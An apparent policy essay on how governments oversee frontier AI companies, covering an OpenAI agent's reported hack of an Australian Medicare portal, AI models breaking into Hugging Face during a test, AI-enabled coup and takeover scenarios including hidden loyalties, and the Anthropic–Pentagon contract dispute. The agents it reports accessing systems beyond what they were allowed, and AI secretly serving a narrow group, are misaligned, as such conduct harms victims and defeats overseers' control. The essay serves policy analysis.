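Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk, and it let other cryptographers check the work. Both decisions look sensible. But a government can take part in such a decision only after the company recognises that its discovery is dangerous.

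### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Australia's experience with OpenAI shows how a company that is slow to share what it knows can leave a government uninformed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

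| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
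| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies | 92 |

OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and it found out only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited at least another 29 days before telling Services Australia. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", which helps to explain why nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, but the government was responsible for the remaining delay.

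Australian officials could do nothing about the breach for 83 days because they did not know about it. Once they knew, they could secure the portal, set up a taskforce and review their other systems. The breach also gave the government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation, which it plans to do in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. At that point the agent had potentially compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

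OpenAI kept some control over what happened after the email arrived. Government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready. Görgen notes that OpenAI instead left the breach off a list of incidents it published days after the email, although the list accompanied the company's own protocol for reporting such incidents.

Australian officials had been paying attention to OpenAI's agents. On 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned Australians about OpenAI's models because of a different incident. The models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use, while trying to complete a test of their hacking skills.

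### When the company does not know either

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI also missed its agents' access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered this access.

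AI companies have the records before governments do but, as these cases show, may not read them. Görgen cites reporting that OpenAI employees warned management, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. A law requiring companies to disclose what they know would not have helped in the first weeks of the Medicare breach, because OpenAI apparently did not know about it. The law would also have to require companies to check for such incidents.

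The same cases are slightly encouraging for governments, because they show that independent researchers and the victims of an AI agent can sometimes discover what the agent did without the developer's help. They are best able to do so when the agent accesses someone else's computers. Outsiders have no comparable way to discover what a model can do if it has never left the company.

Reporting duties don't guarantee speed either. Auditors examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the national privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency took 50 days or more to report 71% of them after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI was faster, at 29 days, but the comparison slightly favors it because its own agent was the intruder, while Services Australia was reporting breaches of data it held.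 A government that wants faster disclosure from AI companies will probably need to do more than set a legal deadline.

### What public testing bodies can find out

In August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that "governments neither understand nor control AI". That claim was more accurate then than it is now. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park that led several countries to set up AI safety institutes. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

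Neither institute began with resources close to a frontier company's. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, so this gap matters less than it may appear. The institutes' harder problems are competing with the companies for skilled staff and getting access to the right models in time.

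The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a good example of what government testers can do. It found the model far behind the best closed models at hacking. The testers did not need Moonshot's permission to study Kimi K3, because its weights are open, and they had versions of the closed models that ordinary customers cannot get.

The testers could measure what the models do, which is most of the understanding an official needs when deciding whether a model threatens government networks. They could not necessarily explain why the models behave as they do. But even Bremmer and Suleyman credit companies with understanding only "most of" what they create, and OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents' break-ins suggests that companies understand no more than that.

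The more serious limit is that much of the access is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic let CAISI evaluate their models by agreement. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, but soon took it down. The British institute has also relied on agreements with companies. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests were any good.

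Companies may be under more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access to advanced models and regular consultation about major launches. After the June order against Anthropic's models, a company would have good reason to comply. This expectation can give officials much the same access as a law would, but it depends on how much the current administration cares, and courts cannot enforce it.

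The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September does less to inform officials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the signatories have since set themselves. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and officials will learn the results only if a company shares them.

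Some duties are legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it does not give state officials access to the models. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the US federal government a narrower power, requiring developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

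The American arrangement gives officials up to 30 days with a model before it goes on sale. That would not have been enough in the two most worrying cases of 2026, because the agent that hacked the Medicare portal was internal and the models that found the weaknesses in cryptography were unreleased. If a company keeps its best model for its own use, the testing period never begins, and officials may not know that the model exists.

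## How a lead in AI research could make one company a rival to a state

A company that keeps its best model for internal use can put it to work on building the next one. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could eventually give the leading AI company a degree of power that only states have had until now. Ajeya Cotra studies how fast AI is likely to advance. Her argument has five steps:

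1. People increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to patch the vulnerabilities that AI can find. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and armies against other armies' AI.
2. AI speeds up AI research. Better models do more of the research, which produces better models sooner.
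3. A lead that stays the same in months grows in capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. If each month brings far more progress, the same few months will separate much less equal systems.
4. Everyone else's defences stop working. Neither ordinary institutions nor rival companies' models can protect people from the leader's system, so they need that system itself.
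5. The state comes to rely on one company, because its police and armed forces cannot do their work without that company's AI.

Cotra writes that if the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive rather than the chain of command, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole US government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She calls this plausible and says both scenarios depend on how quickly AI research accelerates.

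Under Emerson's dependence rule, a company gains leverage over a government as the alternatives to its product get worse. If only one company's AI can stop an attack, rival models may be worth almost nothing to the government, and the company's leverage approaches the full value of its AI. By the same rule, the government has leverage over the company, which needs things such as permits, electricity and protection from rivals and thieves. Cotra's argument leaves this out. To dominate a state, a company would have to stop needing the state's help as well as become indispensable.

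The fourth step needs more support than Cotra gives it. A state needs the leader's system for protection only if somebody is attacking with a system that strong. Criminals or a foreign army might buy or steal the leader's system. If they can buy it, the government usually can too, and it then depends on the company as any customer depends on a sole supplier. If the attacker is instead the company itself, buying its protection would amount to paying extortion, and the government would have good reason to use force while it still could.

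### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two companies improve along the same path, with one of them *L* months behind the other, and capability doubles every *T* months. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then:

ratio = 2<sup>L/T</sup>

If capability doubles once a year, a company with a three-month lead is about 19% more capable than its follower (2<sup>3/12</sup> ≈ 1.19). If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the company eight times as capable (2<sup>3</sup> = 8), because three months now include three doublings instead of a quarter of one.

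The gap takes time to open, and it closes again if the acceleration ends. Suppose the leader's capability doubles yearly until a breakthrough, then monthly for six months, then yearly again once the easy improvements run out. The follower goes through the same stages three months later.

| Months since the leader's breakthrough | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
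| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 to 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.19 |

In this example, the leader is more than four times as capable as the follower for five months. A company that wanted lasting power would have to use those months to make its lead permanent, for instance by buying up scarce chips or sabotaging its rivals. If it just kept selling its product, it would be back where it started after nine months.

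The gap may also not stay at three months. The leader could extend its lead by using its better AI to raise more money and rent more compute. It could also lose its lead if staff leave and take their experience with them, or if rivals copy its methods. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

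Rankings have changed quickly so far. After those departures, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the top again had "dropped to zero". Less than two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of AI capability, up from 30 for Google's previous model of that class and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Progress was evidently still slow enough for a large company to catch up. The table above suggests that catching up could matter less in a faster period, because the leader might do something irreversible first.

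### Why a ratio is not yet power

The formula gives the same answer whatever "capability" means, so an eightfold ratio could represent a trivial or an enormous advantage. An index such as Artificial Analysis's summarises scores on a set of tests, so a model that scores 53 is not 1.77 times as capable as one that scores 30 in any militarily useful sense.

Effective training compute has clearer units. It measures how much raw computation a developer would need to match a model's performance without better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that it grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold counting improvements made after the main training run. At those rates, a company with a three-month lead has about 1.8 or 2.3 times its rival's effective compute. Yet Cotra calls the leading models interchangeable, so having twice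 a rival's effective compute evidently brings little power by itself.

An eightfold ratio would be larger, but still modest compared with past progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4, again counting improvements made after training, had around ten million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a barely coherent model from about four years earlier. That is roughly 23 doublings, while an eightfold lead is three. If capability doubled every week, a three-month lead would be 13 doublings, more than half the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. By this measure, Cotra's scenario seems to need progress much faster than monthly doubling or a lead much longer than three months.

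However, a small lead can matter a great deal in tasks that have a threshold for success. In the joint British and American hacking tests, the best closed models could take over targets that Kimi K3, some months behind them, could not. A company that was slightly ahead in general might therefore be the only one able to break into a particular network. In other tasks, such as drafting contracts, a company might be eight times better than its rivals and gain only more customers.

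Turning research into weapons takes materials, factories and tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning or simulation. They expect a smaller speedup in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A company with a research lead would therefore probably gain an advantage in hacking and codebreaking before it had new physical weapons. It would also have to build and test those weapons on some state's territory, and they would be harder to hide than software.

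Political power would be even harder for a company to gain. A company that can disable a power grid can threaten a government, but to govern in its place, it would need people or machines to collect taxes, run courts and put down resistance. Today, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

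The whole argument depends on the claim that AI will make AI research much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this claim by comparing growth rates. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems could do grows more than 500 times as fast. The difference hardly matters at first because AI starts from a small base.

Suppose people do 100 units of research a year, growing at 5% a year, and AI does one unit, growing 26-fold each year. The total rises from 101 to 131 after one year and to about 786 after two. This calculation assumes that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of human work and that research needs nothing besides labor. But AI researchers test their ideas on chips, and extra researchers without extra chips would have to wait to use them.

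In an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and other critical components, along with a retreat from open research, were limiting how fast AI could scale. These limits might slow the whole field without making companies more equal, since a company that stops publishing its methods also becomes harder to catch.

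AI companies use AI in their research, but people disagree about what this means. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some observers see it as a step towards fully automated research and a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities, while others see it as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already used.

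The best direct evidence from a frontier company favours the second group. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating parts of the work, with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

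Research may have sped up only a little despite these figures, because writing code is only part of it. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 70% + 3% = 73% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.37 times. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.43 times. To go faster than that, researchers would also have to shorten the other 70%, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean.

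Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International also links self-improvement to a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models launched between 13 October and 18 November.

Kavukcuoglu's claim does not flatly contradict the October report, because AI could be a major factor in some improvements without making the whole research process much faster. He was also speaking some weeks after the report, and things may have changed by then. The incentives differed too. A safety report is more reassuring if research is not accelerating, while the head of a lab that analysts had recently dismissed has good reason to describe its progress as striking. The October finding deserves more weight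 because it came from a dedicated assessment, but it covers one company and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expect much faster progress. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the date only slightly earlier.

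The group's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

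Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If they are right, Google DeepMind's result may not be typical of leading AI companies. That would fit Cotra's argument, because a large lead would begin with one company speeding up while its competitors do not. But an estimate made from outside the company is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the forecast has moved by more than a year within a few months and could move back.

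### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

Cotra mostly asks how a company could become stronger than a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a state from within. It considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

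One danger is AI that is loyal to a leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If a head of state replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only that person, nobody would be left to refuse, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. This danger comes more from governments than from companies, since governments command the armies and offices where people would be replaced.

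Hidden loyalties are the risk factor that depends most on AI developers. A system with hidden loyalties might appear to serve the law while secretly favouring a small group. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if AI has replaced the employees who might otherwise notice. The customer could then wrongly believe it controlled the system, which would make the dependence that Cotra describes much more dangerous.

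The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few senior people in a company or government might be the only ones able to use a system with superhuman abilities, and could use it to gain power before anyone else had a comparable one. Frontier companies already have exclusive access to their unreleased models, as the discoveries about cryptography showed. Those models were not superhuman in every field a coup would require, and the companies reported what they had found, though they could have kept it to themselves.

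Of the three dangers, only exclusive access requires a company to be ahead of its rivals. A government could buy loyal AI from a company in third place, and a popular model could have hidden loyalties without being the best. Competition among companies therefore reduces the danger of exclusive access, which Cotra emphasises, more than it reduces the other two.

### Estimates of the probability

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post on the LessWrong forum by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points.

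Both figures rest on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. The other is that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people who control them intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption should lower the figures. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and gives alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 and get about 9%. The company-led routes would come to about 3%. (The cases in which alignment fails are not safe ones. They drop out of the calculation because the AI, rather than a small group of people, might end up in control.)

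The estimates are also judgements, which nonplus describes as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, with wide ranges around the results. Breaking the question into parts can expose mistakes in reasoning, but the inputs are still guesses. No past case is similar enough to show how often such an event happens, so the difference between 8% and, say, 4% means very little.

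The ranking of the routes is more informative because readers can check the reasons behind it. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. That company and part of the state would then gain power together at everyone else's expense, so it would be misleading to say that power had moved from the state to the company.

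### Whether a government could stop the company

nonplus puts the company-led routes at only 8% mainly because the company's own government stands in the way. Officials can notice that a company is growing too strong, and they are able to intervene. This is the main objection to Cotra's argument, and it has some support from experience. When the US government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic complied, and it is hard to see how it could have resisted. Its staff, offices and computers were all within reach of the law.

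Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a state. The executive branch might then decide which models a company could release and what values they should have. Linch did not find this reassuring, since it would concentrate power in the executive branch instead. Linch's argument suggests that the more powerful a company appears, the sooner its government will want to take control.

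The objection fails if the government cannot see what is happening. The June order concerned models that anyone could buy. A company that kept its strongest system to itself would give officials much less to react to. They could see its data centres and perhaps its electricity use, but they could not tell from those whether the computers were serving customers or designing the next model. Cotra's proposal that companies should have to sell any model they use internally is partly aimed at this problem.

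Governments may also have too little time to respond. In the worked example, the leader's advantage grows from 19% to eightfold in three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on a response. The June order shows that a president can act within days, so the lack of time is a bigger problem for measures that need legislation than for emergency orders.

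A government may also depend on the company too much to act against it. American forces were still using Claude even while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic, though other companies could eventually have supplied a replacement. If no other company could, punishing the leading one would weaken the country's defences, and its executives would know that. The government would be in a much stronger position if it acted before the company's rivals fell far behind.

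The state might not want to act against the leading company. A president who expects the company to help with a war, an election or the contest with China may protect it, and the officials able to see the danger may answer to that president. The person who should stop the company would then be its ally, which may be why nonplus counts an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company as one of the two most likely routes.

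Finally, the company's AI might become strong enough to defeat the state's use of force, by disabling its weapons or building better ones. This condition is the most speculative and the hardest to meet, because a power cut or a police raid could stop the company at any time before it succeeds. The company would probably need the government to miss or ignore the warning signs for long enough.

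## What governments can force AI companies to do

An older objection to Bremmer also rests on governments' control over the places where companies operate. Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2021 that companies remain subject to states because companies, unlike states, have no territory, armed forces or lawful authority over a population.

Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, reached the same conclusion a year later from recent news. The Chinese government asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American company. The US government restricted chip exports to China, although this hurt some American firms. Elon Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and had no answer when a European commissioner reminded him that he must follow EU rules. Drezner thinks one should never underestimate "the structural dependence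 of capital on the state", which reverses the Marxist claim that the state depends on capital. He accepts that some corporations hold real power for a generation or two. But he notes that scholars made similar claims about multinationals fifty years ago, and decades of later research found that multinationals had not transformed world politics.

Later events have weakened some of his evidence. He took Meta's falling share price in 2022 as a sign that technology companies' power was fleeting, and Meta is now one of the four companies that together spend over $700 billion a year. But a company's bad year has little bearing on whether states can control it.

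Bremmer's best reply is that states can punish companies, but that punishment is of little use to a government that needs what the company makes. In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not end most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA relied on the work. The United States had everything on Walt's list but could make little use of it. The powers on the list also help a state only when the company is within its borders. In 2022, Ukraine had territory, an army and a lawful government, but could not get Starlink coverage near Crimea.

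A state can usually stop a frontier AI company in its territory from doing something, but forcing the company to do something is harder. The US government tried both in 2026.

### The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that relies on a contract gets only what the supplier agrees to sell. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the Pentagon tried to change the terms Anthropic had agreed to.

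Much of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

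These two limits were set out in writing, but Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it appears to.

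In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) gives a practical reason for the Pentagon to decide for itself which lawful uses of an AI system to allow. If a mission depends on a system whose supplier reserves control over some lawful uses, commanders cannot be certain what the system will do.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might use emergency production powers to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months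 for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

Negotiations continued even after Hegseth formally signed the label on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

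### Two labels and two courts

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. The two laws have similar definitions, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
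| What that person might do | sabotage or subvert a national security system | sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | unlawful, 27 August 2026 | lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 with attacks on the military's computer systems in mind. The law requires the secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The record did not show which alternatives the department had considered, and its whole case rested on a four-page memo.

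The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. At first it warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could do neither once the Pentagon had the model, and the government then warned instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin concluded that only the government's distrust of Anthropic remained, and that the distrust came mainly from the company's statements in the press.

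In her ruling, Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not order the Pentagon to buy or use anything. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the label made under the 2018 law during the case. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the label. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a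 supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, and worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

This worry is reasonable. Training can lead a model to refuse a task even if nobody intended it to, and in 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But any company's model might do this, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, which nobody denied the Pentagon could do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat.

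Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which the majority thought Anthropic met. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had been much more critical of Hegseth than her colleagues were at the hearing in May.

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction is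 based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that sided with the executive.

The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. By then, one label on Anthropic had been struck down, but the other was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of work done for the department.

### What each side gained

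The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic because it was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of the annualised revenue Anthropic reached later in 2026. The label was a far greater threat. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, or at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

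The government's leverage therefore came mostly from its influence over Anthropic's other customers, where it had the least legal support. Neither Section 3252 nor any other law that the government cited allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers soon retreated from the ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, they told Lin's court that under Section 3252 contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a tool for writing the Pentagon's software. Customers frightened by the ban might well have left Anthropic before the lawyers said this.

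The Pentagon never got the two uses it wanted from Anthropic, but it may have got them from other companies. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". If OpenAI's models can do the work, the Pentagon lost little by losing Claude. This fits the dependence rule, since having alternatives allowed the department to punish Anthropic.

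The US government had fewer alternatives for hacking. By April, the White House was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun to use it. Officials were treating Anthropic as both a security risk and a national security partner.

Anthropic kept its two limits and won a ruling that the government may not punish a company for criticising it, but it lost a customer and spent much of the year in court. The Pentagon's gain could outlast the dispute, because if the appeal ruling stands, later suppliers considering a similar refusal will have to reckon with exclusion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling because it makes contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the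 case, so its objection is unsurprising, but the uncertainty is real. A smaller company might give in without a lawsuit.

### Emergency production powers

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry in the name of national defence. Its best-known power lets the government make a company accept an order and fill it before other customers' orders. In 2023, President Biden used a different part of the Act to impose reporting requirements on AI developers.

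Lin noticed that the two threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger.

It is unclear whether the Act would have worked. It clearly lets the government get priority over other customers for a product that a company already sells, such as time on its computers. But the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already changed the policy for military customers, so its terms were negotiable. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, and no court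 had to decide the question.

If the government had won that argument, it would have had the two uses immediately, because the model was already running on the government's systems and only the contract prevented them. Making Anthropic train a new model for autonomous weapons would have been much harder, because the Act is better suited to obtaining goods such as steel than to compelling research. The company's researchers would have had to do skilled work that they objected to, and officials would have struggled to tell deliberately poor work from honest failure.

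### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government was far more effective in June, when it wanted Anthropic to stop doing something. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and took effect immediately. The letter required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals out, so the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that day but kept its other models available. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

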